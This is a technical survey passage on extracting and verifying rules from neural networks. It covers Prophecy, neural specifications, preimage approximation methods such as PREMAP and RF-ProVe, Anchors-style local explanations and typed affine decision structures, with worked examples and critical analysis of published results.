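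If the first attempt fails, Prophecy fixes every neuron in the layer at its exact value for one supporting example. If this fails too, it fixes the input as well. Fixing the input always succeeds, so the algorithm is guaranteed to stop, but it only confirms the output for one input that the network has already classified. Fixing the layer's values adds little more, because in a network without connections that bypass the layer, those values determine the output. A rule that Prophecy reports as proved is therefore informative only if the first attempt succeeded.

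The 2019 version shrank the region more gradually. It first added the on/off states that all the supporting examples had in common. If the proof still failed, it fixed the state of every neuron in the layer to match one example. The neurons' values could still vary, so even a proof at this step could cover untested inputs. If this proof also failed, the method discarded the rule. Gopinath and colleagues also suggest adding counterexamples to the dataset and retraining the tree, though this may take many solver calls.

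### Rules for handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate Prophecy on a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, max pooling, and fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons. The chosen property was that the network correctly classifies an image as a particular digit, with a separate label for misclassified images. They report three example rules:

| Output property | Conditions | Support | Test precision | Test recall |
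|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as 2 | 15 on/off states in the 32-neuron layer | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| Correctly classified as 5 | 12 thresholds in the 10-neuron layer | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| Misclassified | 7 thresholds in the 32-neuron layer | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three rules have 100% precision on the training data because Prophecy keeps only pure leaves, so this precision is weak evidence of how accurate they are on new images. If the rule for 2 had been chosen in advance, its 917 training examples without an exception would suggest an error rate below about 0.33%. But the tree learner chose the conditions to fit those examples, so the rule's error rate on the test data is higher, at 5.34%.

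The rule for 5 comes close to restating that 5 has the highest score, like "C is on" in the thermometer example, even though it looks like the best of the three rules. The 10-neuron layer holds the scores for the ten digits, and the rule requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other digits to stay below 1,779. These bounds already guarantee that 5 scores higher than those eight, so Marabou only had to prove that 5 also scores higher than 9, whose score may be as high as 2,664. Marabou proved the rule in 15 seconds on the first attempt.

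The rule for 2 is more interesting because it describes an earlier layer, but Marabou could prove only part of it. It showed that, within the ranges of the supporting examples, the network never scores any of the digits 4 to 9 higher than 2. The queries for 0, 1 and 3 timed out, so the network might still predict one of those digits for some image that meets the rule's conditions. The whole process took 20 minutes.

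Marabou also checks a different property from the one the tree learned. The tree's labels record whether the network correctly predicts a 2, but Marabou checks only whether it predicts a 2. Correctness depends on a human label, which doesn't exist for every possible image. Some exceptions in the test data may be other digits that the network mistook for a 2, and these don't contradict the claim that Marabou checks.

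The same problem arises with a network that predicts the noise of an airfoil. Prophecy learned rules for when the prediction was within 0.192 of the true value, but the true value is unknown for new inputs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore tried to prove instead that the output stays within its range on the supporting examples, widened by 0.192 on each side. Such a proof can rule out wild predictions but can't show that a prediction is accurate.

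The rule for misclassified images has little support, but its 80% precision is far better than chance because the network rarely makes mistakes. Such rules can help monitor a network in use or repair it.

These rules can also save computation. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used rules from an early pooling layer of a larger MNIST network to classify some images without running the remaining layers. With rules that were at least 98% accurate on validation images, running time fell by 22%, but accuracy also fell from 99.43% to 99.03%, which is about 70% more errors.

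### Rules for a vision-language model

Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by choosing between captions such as "car" and "truck". It correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 images of cars and trucks. The researchers used the 97 misclassified images and 400 correctly classified ones to look for rules that predict whether CLIP is right. They recorded 263,168 activations per image from the 18th layer of its image encoder, and Prophecy extracted the rules in 81 seconds.

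The best rule for correct classifications has six thresholds and a support of 277. Its precision fell from 100% on the training images to 66.99% on the test images, with a recall of 69.00%. These percentages imply that the test set contained 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones. The rule selected 103 images, of which 69 were correctly classified. Choosing images at random would have given a precision of 67.1%, so the rule did no better than chance.

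The best rule for misclassified images selected 11 test images, of which four were misclassified. Choosing 11 at random would find between three and four on average. With 263,168 activations to choose from and only 348 training images, a tree learner can easily find thresholds that separate the training examples by chance. Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM behavior", but these test results don't support that. The experiment shows only that the extraction can handle a layer of this size.

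A second experiment used four labels to separate cars from trucks as well as correct from incorrect classifications. The rule for correctly classified cars had a test precision of 59%, compared with the 34% of test images that were correctly classified cars. This improvement could come entirely from recognising cars. CLIP classified 50 of the 71 cars in the test set correctly, so a rule that selected all cars and nothing else would have had a precision of 70%.

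### Breaking up proofs for aircraft collision avoidance

Layer patterns gave more convincing results on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network that Gopinath and colleagues studied takes the distance to another aircraft, its relative position and heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right) and selects the one with the lowest score. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. With 384,221 labelled inputs, learning the patterns took about 45 seconds per layer.

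Safety requirements for this system have the form A ⇒ B, where A describes a set of situations and B is the advisory the network should give. Proving such a statement directly can take hours. A layer pattern σ splits the proof into two easier ones, A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B. The first involves only the part of the network up to that layer, and the second can be reused for other requirements with the same advisory.

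One requirement was that the network output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is far away. Reluplex, the solver that preceded Marabou, took about 31 minutes to prove this directly. The researchers instead used the fifth-layer pattern with a support of 109,417. They had to tighten it until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Reluplex then proved σ ⇒ B in five minutes and A ⇒ σ in two, for a total of seven minutes. The support figure is for the pattern before tightening, so the proved version may cover fewer inputs.

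Two other requirements fit the pattern less well. For one of them, the direct proof hadn't finished after 12 hours, and the pattern covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 known inputs in A. The researchers divided the proof into many smaller checks, some for the activation patterns they had seen and others for the rest of A. The first batch took an hour, and the longest check in the second took 2 hours and 10 minutes. For the last requirement, the time fell from five hours to just over an hour and a half. Some of these gains may come from running the checks in parallel, since the times don't measure total computation.

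The researchers also translated the 3,600 input properties into ranges of the original inputs. For each convex region, a linear program finds a box inside it. One box guarantees "clear of conflict" when the distance is between 39,688 and 60,760, the other aircraft's angle is between 1.57 and 1.59 radians, its heading is −3.14, and the two speeds lie within stated limits. This rule is easy to read, but it applies only at one exact heading, so the box has no volume. Experts on the system confirmed some of the rules found this way.

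### One pattern for a whole class

A class may need many Prophecy rules, each for a single layer. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, instead look for one on/off pattern per class that spans all the hidden layers. Rather than train a tree, they include a neuron in the pattern if it has the same state for at least 99% of the class's training images.

On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, Marabou proved that every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 is classified as a 1. The proof covers the whole input space, without Prophecy's restriction to the ranges of supporting examples. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. If a neuron has to agree on all the training images, fewer neurons qualify and the pattern covers 1,124 of the test images. But Marabou could then rule out only two of the nine other digits,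 even among images close to one particular example.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gets higher coverage by removing conditions that the proof doesn't need. As in the 2019 relaxation method, it drops the condition on one neuron at a time and uses the solver to check whether the rule still holds. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of the test images from 71.5% to 98.8%. The search took 751 solver calls, each with a five-minute limit. Dropping the conditions on random groups of neurons took only 33 calls, but gave a pattern of 532 neurons with 93.0% coverage.

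VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, is too large for even a few solver calls. Geng and colleagues instead use adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the network, to estimate which of the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers they studied matter. The resulting patterns cover about 40% of the training images in their classes, and none of the adversarial examples generated from those images followed the pattern of the original class. Without a solver that can handle the network, the evidence for these patterns comes only from samples.

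## Finding input regions where one output property holds

A rule over input features can be applied without running the network, unlike a rule over hidden neurons. For the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, applying the rule "if x₁ > 1/2 and x₂ > 1/2, the class is A" takes two comparisons. The rule is true for every input, because the network predicts A exactly when x₂ > 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ > 1, and two numbers above 1/2 add up to more than 1. The box defined by the rule has an area of 1/4 and class A has an area of 3/8, so the rule covers 2/3 of the class.

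No larger axis-aligned box fits inside class A. A second box, with x₁ between 1/4 and 1/2 and x₂ > 3/4, raises the coverage to 5/6. Adding more boxes brings the coverage closer to 1 but, as with the earlier staircases, it never reaches 1.

### Why the exact preimage is hard to compute

The preimage of an output property is the set of inputs that produce it. For a ReLU network, one can compute the preimage by going through the network's linear regions one at a time. Within each region, a property such as "A has the highest score" becomes a set of linear inequalities, so the preimage is a union of flat-sided pieces, or polytopes. But there can be exponentially many regions, and probably no general method avoids this problem.

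In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the inputs on a finite grid that violate a given safety property is #P-complete. Problems in NP involve deciding whether a solution exists, while problems in #P involve counting the solutions. For the proof, they turned a logical formula into a network whose violating inputs correspond one to one to the ways of making the formula true, so counting the violations also counts the formula's solutions. A formula with 100 variables can have up to 2^100 solutions. Finding an exact preimage in a form whose size is easy to compute is therefore #P-hard, because its size would give the same count.

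Exact counting still works for small networks. The algorithm by Marzari and colleagues uses a verifier to check whether a region contains inputs that violate the property and inputs that satisfy it. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. For a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the algorithm found 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points.

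Covering a class with boxes takes many boxes when its borders are diagonal. Suppose one cuts the unit square into quarters, keeps the quarters that lie wholly in class A, and quarters those that contain both classes again. Each round halves the missing part of class A but doubles the number of boxes. After seven rounds, 64 boxes cover 99.5% of the class, although two oblique tests describe it exactly.

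### Certifying part of the preimage

A more practical goal is an under-approximation, a set of regions where the property provably holds but which may not cover the whole preimage. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced a method for this, and *PREMAP* (2024) extended it. The method replaces the network with a simpler function that never exceeds the network's score, so wherever the simpler function is positive, the score must be positive too.

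To build this function, the method first finds a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron's z within the region. A neuron that is always on or always off is already linear. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Combining these bounds through the layers gives a linear lower bound on the score.

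In the two-neuron network, both z values range from −1 to 1 over the unit square. The score is h₁ − h₂, so a lower bound needs the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂. With α = 1,

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 3)/2.

Every input with x₁ + 3x₂ > 3 is therefore in class A. This region is a triangle of area 1/6, which covers 4/9 of the class.

Splitting the region tightens the bounds. Cutting the square at x₂ = 1/2 and repeating the calculation on the upper half certifies every input with x₁ + 2x₂ > 2, which raises the coverage to 2/3. Splitting on whether h₂ is on works even better. The bound becomes x₁ + x₂ − 1 when h₂ is off and 2x₂ − 1 when it is on. In each case, the bound is positive exactly where the network predicts A, so this one split recovers the whole preimage.

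PREMAP repeats this process automatically:

1. Compute the linear bounds on a region and keep the part where they guarantee the property.
2. Use random samples to estimate how much of the preimage in each region remains uncertified.
3. Split the region with the largest uncertified part, either on an input feature or on a neuron.
4. Compute new bounds on both halves, and repeat until the coverage reaches a target or the time runs out.

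The method also adjusts each α to make the certified part as large as possible. If it stops early, the pieces certified so far remain valid. Linear upper bounds similarly give an over-approximation, which contains the whole preimage and possibly some other inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on a network with 20 hidden neurons that assigns a position to one of four parking lots. For the first lot, the exact method took 52 minutes and produced 10 polytopes. PREMAP covered 95.7% of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds.

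Splitting on input features worked well for controllers with few inputs, but images required splits on neurons. On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, the researchers let a patch of pixels take any values and looked for the preimage, the set of values that left the classification correct. For a 7 × 7 patch in a corner, seven polytopes covered 86% of the preimage. For a 4 × 4 patch in the centre, 678 polytopes covered only 43%, probably because central pixels affect more neurons.

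PREMAP proves that the property holds throughout each polytope, but it estimates from samples how much of the input region the polytopes cover. In another MNIST test, where every pixel could change by up to 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran for 267 seconds without an answer. PREMAP took three seconds to cover the region with two polytopes, and Zhang and colleagues report the coverage as 100% "up to sampling error". A gap too small for the samples to hit could still contain a misclassified image, so the result doesn't replace the proof that α,β-CROWN was run to find.

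In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) made the method faster and added confidence intervals for the volumes. Their version, PREMAP2, chooses which neurons to split by how much each split is likely to tighten the bounds, and it draws new samples when a region has too few. In tests on traffic signs with small patches of arbitrary pixels, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes on 85% of the tasks for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for the original method.

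The original PREMAP can be a better choice than PREMAP2 for some networks. Björklund and colleagues used only neuron splits in PREMAP2, even for controllers with few inputs. On Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task, PREMAP2 reached 47% coverage in ten minutes. The original PREMAP had covered 75% of the same preimage in about three minutes by splitting on input features.

### Learning boxes from samples

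Certified polytopes can have many oblique sides, which makes them hard to read. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, gave up certainty to get simple boxes. Their method, RF-ProVe, learns rules from pure leaves as Prophecy does, but the tests use input features and each box has to pass a further check:

1. Draw inputs uniformly from the region of interest (20,000 in the main experiments) and use the network to label each one by whether its output has the property.
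2. Train a set of axis-aligned trees, each on a different random resample of these inputs. In the experiments, the trees had a depth of at most five.
3. Take every leaf of the first tree that contains only inputs with the property. The tests on its path define a box.
4. Draw n new inputs uniformly from each box and run them through the network. Discard the box if even one of them lacks the property.
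5. Remove any box that lies wholly inside another, and estimate the coverage of the remaining boxes from a separate sample.
6. Stop if the coverage has reached the target. Otherwise, continue with the next tree.

The trees resemble a random forest, but they don't vote. Each one only suggests boxes.

The number of new inputs follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of a box's volume that has the property. The chance that n independent inputs all have it is p^n. If p is below a required purity R, this chance is less than R^n. To keep it below δ, choose n so that R^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln R, which is negative, gives

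n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this is 6.908/0.01005 ≈ 687.3, so 688 samples are enough. A box that is less than 99% pure then has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives the 3/n bound from the first section. The number of samples doesn't depend on the network's size or the number of input features.

### What the sampling bound leaves open

A box that passes can still contain counterexamples. On the two-neuron network, the box with x₁ > 0.49 and x₂ > 1/2 extends slightly beyond class A, and about 0.02% of its volume, in one corner, belongs to class B. All 688 inputs would miss that corner about 87% of the time, so RF-ProVe would usually accept the box even though the rule is false. A learned threshold will rarely fall exactly on the border, so small errors of this kind are likely. The guarantee also concerns volume, so the rule would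 usually be wrong in practice if most real inputs fell in that corner.

Testing many boxes also raises the risk of accepting an impure one, because δ applies to each box separately. If 1,024 candidate boxes are all slightly too impure and each has a 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep the total risk at 0.1%, one can divide δ by the number of boxes. For R = 0.99, this only about doubles the sample size per box, from 688 to 1,377. Marzari and colleagues don't appear to make this adjustment. They report that 1,024 boxes need fewer than 1.5 million samples for R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which fits the unadjusted total of about 1.4 million but not the adjusted total of about 2.8 million.

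The procedure has two smaller gaps. If a leaf already contains n training inputs with the property, RF-ProVe accepts it without drawing new ones. As with Prophecy's pure leaves, those inputs are not an independent test. Always drawing new inputs would fix this. The second gap is that the proof of the overall error bound does not account for overlap between boxes. Suppose two boxes of equal size share 90% of their volume, and 1% of each box lacks the property, all of it outside the overlap. The error of their union is then about 1.8%.

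Marzari and colleagues also prove a coverage guarantee, which assumes that the preimage consists of sufficiently wide boxes and that every small cell inside it receives about n training inputs. With their settings and CartPole's four input dimensions, the guarantee would require more than 1.4 billion training inputs, but they used 20,000. In practice, RF-ProVe therefore relies on the coverage it estimates in step 5.

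### How the methods compare

The researchers compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP, the exact method, and ε-ProVe, their earlier single-tree sampling method. They used VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and three simulated control tasks. The required purity was 99.5%. The error in the table is the share of the returned volume that lacks the property.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
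|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
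| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's main advantage is that it uses few regions. On Dubinsrejoin, it was the only method to reach the 90% target, and it needed about a seventh as many regions as PREMAP. ε-ProVe was faster on CartPole and the lunar lander. The comparison doesn't include PREMAP2.

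The region counts are not fully comparable either. PREMAP's linear bounds give its regions oblique sides, although Marzari and colleagues write that all the methods return axis-aligned boxes. Unlike PREMAP's regions, RF-ProVe's may also overlap. Still, 136 boxes are much easier for a reader to use than 1,002 polytopes, if an error of 0.3% is acceptable.

Testing the boxes on new inputs greatly reduced the error on two of the three control tasks. Without this testing, the error was 3.5% on the lunar lander and 3.4% on Dubinsrejoin, but only 0.39% on CartPole. On artificial data with up to 30 inputs, RF-ProVe kept its coverage above 75% and its error below 5%.

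Preimages can also help during training. The training loop in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate preimages to locate regions where a network meant to certify a controller's safety violates its requirements, whereas a single counterexample would show only that such a region exists.

### Rules around a single input

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Anchors in 2018 to explain why a network classified a single input as it did. An anchor is a rule that the chosen input satisfies, and other inputs that satisfy it usually get the same class. The rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get that class. In this literature, its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. *MAnchors* (2025) formalises the method as a search for the rule with the largest coverage among rules whose precision reaches a threshold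 with a stated probability.

For the input (0.9, 0.6) in the two-neuron network, the box with both features above 1/2 has a precision of 100% and applies to a quarter of all inputs. The shorter rule "x₂ > 1/2" has a precision of 75% but applies to half of all inputs. With a precision threshold of 75%, Anchors should therefore select the shorter rule over the one that always holds.

Anchors estimates precision by randomly changing the chosen input, so the estimate depends on how realistic the changed inputs are. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), their distribution is closely related to the one used by LIME, which fits a linear model around one input. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) ran Anchors on 100 people from a dataset of incomes. They required a precision of 0.95, but the rules averaged 0.93.

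LORE (Guidotti and colleagues, 2019) generates artificial inputs around the chosen input and trains a small decision tree on the model's predictions for them. The chosen input's path through the tree gives the rule, and paths to other classes show which changes would alter the prediction. The natural counterpart of precision is the share of artificial inputs in that input's leaf for which the tree and the model agree.

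Agreement with the model can be misleading when the neighbourhood is too narrow. If the neighbourhood contains only one class, a tree can match every prediction without showing where the prediction changes. State and colleagues trained similar local trees on a dataset of German loan applicants. The trees matched the model's predictions on 95% of inputs, but only 65% of applicants received a rule for changing the outcome. State and colleagues explain that some neighbourhoods didn't reach the border between the classes.

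Anchors for different inputs can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original Anchors experiments on data about incomes, reoffending and loans, with four types of model. In every case, some anchors for opposite predictions overlapped. An input in the overlap satisfies both rules, so at least one of them must be wrong about it. Rules that hold without exception cannot conflict in this way. *CFIRE* (2025) criticizes Anchors for often giving only one limit for a feature, as in "x₁ > 1/2", which suggests that the prediction stays the same however large the feature becomes.

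Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a more general limitation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some previously possible combination of predictions on other inputs. For decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor with a precision below 1 is not informative. Because a finite set of points has no volume, a deep enough tree can enclose each of any hundred other inputs in the anchor's box in its own tiny box, give them any combination of classes, and still have exactly the stated precision. Anchors do become informative if the tree's depth is limited.

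Imperfect anchors still have some use despite this result. A precision of 95% means that a random input from the box, drawn from the distribution used to define precision, will have the same class as the explained input 95% of the time. It doesn't guarantee the class of any particular input, such as another applicant's when that applicant wants to know why the decision was different. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative even for trees of unlimited depth.

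### Features that provably fix the prediction

Verification tools can provide that stronger kind of explanation. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) define a sufficient explanation as a set of features that, when fixed at their current values, guarantee the same prediction however the other features vary within stated limits. The set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee.

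For the input (0.9, 0.6), those limits determine which features must be fixed to keep the class at A. If a free feature can take any value between 0 and 1, both must be fixed, because lowering either one far enough changes the class to B. If free features can change by at most 0.2, fixing x₂ is enough, because the class is always A when x₂ = 0.6 and x₁ is at least 0.7. If they can change by at most 0.05, neither feature needs to be fixed.

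The usual algorithm resembles the relaxation method from the previous section, but it frees input features instead of neurons. It needs one verifier check per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image. The resulting set of fixed features is minimal, but it depends on the order in which features are tested, so it may not be the smallest. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks. This class is believed to be harder than NP because the fixed features must guarantee the property for every possible value of the others.

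Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each check needs by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network returns a range for each class that contains the original network's score. In their example, fixing two of three features keeps one score between 15 and 22 and the other between 46 and 55, so the second class always has the higher score. If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, and the method gradually restores neurons. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) builds on the close relationship between the checks, which differ only in which features are fixed.

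In experiments by Bassan and colleagues, most feature sets from heuristic methods were not sufficient. But a provably sufficient set is narrower than a box rule because it fixes continuous features at exact values, so it rarely applies to a second input.

For images, preimages can instead provide a graded measure of how much each part of the image matters to the prediction. Björklund and colleagues place a 4 × 4 patch at different positions and estimate what share of all possible patches would leave the prediction unchanged. On composite images in which only one quadrant mattered, the highlighted pixels were always in that quadrant. But for about a fifth of the images, they found no patch that could change the prediction, so the measure gave no ranking.

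## Choosing between a whole-model tree and targeted rules

Every path through a whole-model tree is also a targeted rule, because inputs that pass the tests on the path get the output in the leaf. These rules never overlap, and together they cover every input. A single targeted rule does not specify the output for inputs outside its precondition. Getting rules from a tree is therefore easy, but building a tree from a few rules is much harder.

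### Turning trees into rules and rules into trees

In a decision tree, the tests along the path to any leaf labelled A form a rule for class A. Together, these rules describe the tree's preimage of A, which is the set of all inputs it assigns to that class. Each rule also holds for the network if the tree is exactly equivalent to it, but is only a conjecture about the network if the tree is an approximation. Even with 99% fidelity, meaning the tree agrees with the network on 99% of inputs, a leaf that receives 1% of inputs could be wrong every time.

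A whole-model tree has to cover the difficult inputs too. For the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the rules "if x₁ > 1/2 and x₂ > 1/2, the class is A" and "if x₂ ≤ 1/2, the class is B" hold without exception and together cover 3/4 of the unit square. The remaining quarter is half A and half B, with a diagonal border between them, so finishing the tree takes either the oblique test x₁ + x₂ > 1 or a staircase of thresholds. Someone who needs only a few reliable rules can leave the remaining quarter uncovered.

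One shortcut is to assign class B by default to any input that the rule for A doesn't cover. This gives the wrong class on 1/8 of the square, so the fidelity is 87.5%. The rule with the default is always right when it predicts A, but wrong in a sixth of the cases where it predicts B. The tree with the single test x₂ > 1/2 has the same fidelity, but all its errors occur when it predicts A, where it is wrong in a quarter of cases. If A means "safe to proceed", the rule with the default is the better choice because it never predicts A wrongly.

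The two kinds of method differ in several other ways:

| | Whole-model tree | Targeted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Every input, or every input within stated limits | Only inputs that meet a precondition |
| Output | The class or the full set of scores | One chosen property |
| Vocabulary | Usually input features, alone or in weighted sums | Input features or hidden neurons |
| Strongest guarantee | The same output as the network throughout the domain | The property holds for every input that meets the precondition |
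| Main cost | Covering every region that inputs can reach | Finding rules with good coverage and proving them |
| Typical failure | The tree is too large, or it gives wrong outputs without warning | Many inputs meet no rule, or a learned rule has exceptions |

Targeted rules offer little advantage for the two-neuron network, because the exact tree gives the network's class for every input with two oblique tests. The neuron rule "h₁ on and h₂ off implies A" also has two conditions, but it covers only 2/3 of class A, and checking it requires the network's hidden layer. Targeted rules are more useful when the exact tree is too large to build or use.

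### Why a narrower question takes less work

Restricting the inputs to a smaller region leaves fewer neurons that can switch on and off. With two inputs, for example, 32 first-layer neurons can produce up to 529 on/off patterns. If only five of them switch within that region, the limit falls to 16.

Asking about a single output property also helps, because leaves with different formulas may all have the property. A worked example in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) illustrates both effects. The network has two inputs, hidden layers of four and three neurons, and one output. Its seven hidden neurons allow 128 combinations, but the exact tree has only 13 leaves after pruning.

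Suppose someone wants to know whether the output can be positive when 2x₂ < −|x₁|. Within this region, every first-layer neuron keeps the same state and two of the three second-layer neurons are always off. The output simplifies to

y = −max(0, −4x₂ − 2),

so only two of the 13 leaves matter. One gives the output 0 and the other gives 4x₂ + 2, which is negative wherever that leaf applies. For the property "the output is not positive", the two leaves merge into one rule.

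The same kind of merging helps with classifiers. A tree that only decides whether a digit is a 2 can treat the nine other digits as one class. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* recommends analysing classes separately for this reason and says that the resulting trees are typically much smaller. However, separation saves nothing in the paper's own example, which has only two classes, because a tree that identifies one class also identifies the other.

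### Typed affine decision structures

The 13-leaf tree is a typed affine decision structure (TADS). These structures come from the symbolic execution described earlier. The software removes infeasible paths and merges equivalent subtrees, so several branches can lead to the same node. "Typed" means that each structure has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, which determines whether two structures can be combined.

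Combining TADS makes it possible to do arithmetic on whole networks. To subtract one TADS from another, the software attaches a copy of the second to every leaf of the first and subtracts the formulas. The result is zero everywhere exactly when the two networks are equivalent. Otherwise, it shows where they differ and by how much. The resulting tree has at most as many leaves as the product of the two original trees' leaf counts.

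*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* uses whole-model trees to compare two networks trained on a continuous version of exclusive or. The training task fixes the output only at the four corners of a square. Both networks fit the corners closely, but their outputs differ by more than 0.3 in eight regions near the centre. When a cutoff of 0.5 turns the outputs into classes, the networks agree at the centre and disagree mainly near the borders between the classes. A few targeted rules could not support this comparison, because the networks might differ on inputs that no rule covers.

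Building the full structure is rarely practical because exhaustive symbolic execution is, according to Schlüter and Nolte, "almost always infeasible" for networks of practical interest. Their alternative is a *partial* TADS, in which some branches stop early. A leaf on such a branch holds formulas for a hidden layer's values and a pointer to the next step of the network's computation. The user can extend any leaf one step at a time, and extending every branch to the end produces the full TADS.

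In the 13-leaf example, a partial TADS could follow only the first-layer pattern for the region 2x₂ < −|x₁| and leave the other three patterns unexpanded. This is enough to prove the targeted rule that the output is not positive in that region. For an input in any other region, the tree computes the first layer and the network's remaining layers compute the output. The partial TADS can still be expanded into a whole-model tree later.

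Another way to limit the work is to analyze only a two-dimensional slice of the input space. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) uses such slices to draw a network's actual decision boundaries. Each first-layer border is a line on the slice, so the limit on the number of regions is the same as for a network with two inputs, even if the full network has hundreds of inputs. The drawing is exact on the slice but proves nothing about inputs outside it.

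For images, restricting the inputs to a small neighbourhood may not be enough. In *The power of typed affine decision structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) tried to prove that an MNIST network gives the same class when every pixel may change by up to ε. Building the tree directly worked only for quite small networks. They attribute this to the neighbourhood's volume, which grows in proportion to ε^784, but that volume is minute for small ε. A more likely explanation is the number of neurons that can switch, because changing every pixel by ε can move a first-layer neuron's z by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. If 784 weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, a change of 0.05 per pixel can move z by almost 2.

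Nolte and colleagues therefore reduce the number of inputs with principal component analysis, which describes each image by the few directions in which the dataset varies most. One of their methods searches around an image only along those directions, so it can find an altered image that fools the network but can't rule out others elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

A second method builds the compression into the network, so that every image is first reduced to k numbers. A proof over these k numbers then covers all 784 pixels, but it has to allow for larger changes, because changing each pixel by ε can move one of the k numbers by up to 28ε. The proof also applies only to the altered network. Nolte and colleagues report that networks trained on compressed images lose only a little accuracy, so altering the network may be worthwhile to get a proof.

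### Trees that start at a hidden layer

A partial TADS puts a tree in front of the remaining network. One can also keep the first part of the network and put a tree after it. This tree must still cover every input, but it uses features the network has already computed.

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, build a separate tree for each hidden layer. They run the training images through the network, record which neurons in the layer are on, and list the distinct patterns. Each pattern gets the class of most of the images that produced it. CART then learns a tree that predicts the class from the on/off states. The table shows results for MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, averaged over three training runs with 55,000 images each:

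| Hidden layer | Distinct patterns | Tests in the tree | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 7 | 161 | 9 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

In the first layer, almost every image has its own pattern. A tree with one leaf for each pattern observed across the whole network, like the trees RENTT builds, would therefore need about as many leaves as there are training images. By the seventh layer, a tree needs only nine tests, the minimum for separating ten classes. But these small trees explain only the last part of the computation, because the earlier layers have already grouped the images by digit.

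Mouton and Davel can shrink the larger trees by discarding rare patterns. Requiring at least 100 images per pattern reduces the fourth layer's tree from 33 tests to nine but lowers its test accuracy from 97.77% to 94.79%. They infer from the similar accuracies that the trees closely mimic the network. Accuracy alone is weak evidence for this, because two models that are each wrong on about 2% of the images could disagree on about 4%.

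On/off states can also lose information that the network uses. In the fifth layer of a narrower network, four images of a 5 had the same on/off pattern as 3,221 images of a 3. The network classified all its training images correctly, so it must have distinguished these digits by how strongly the neurons were on, which a tree that uses only the on/off states cannot do.

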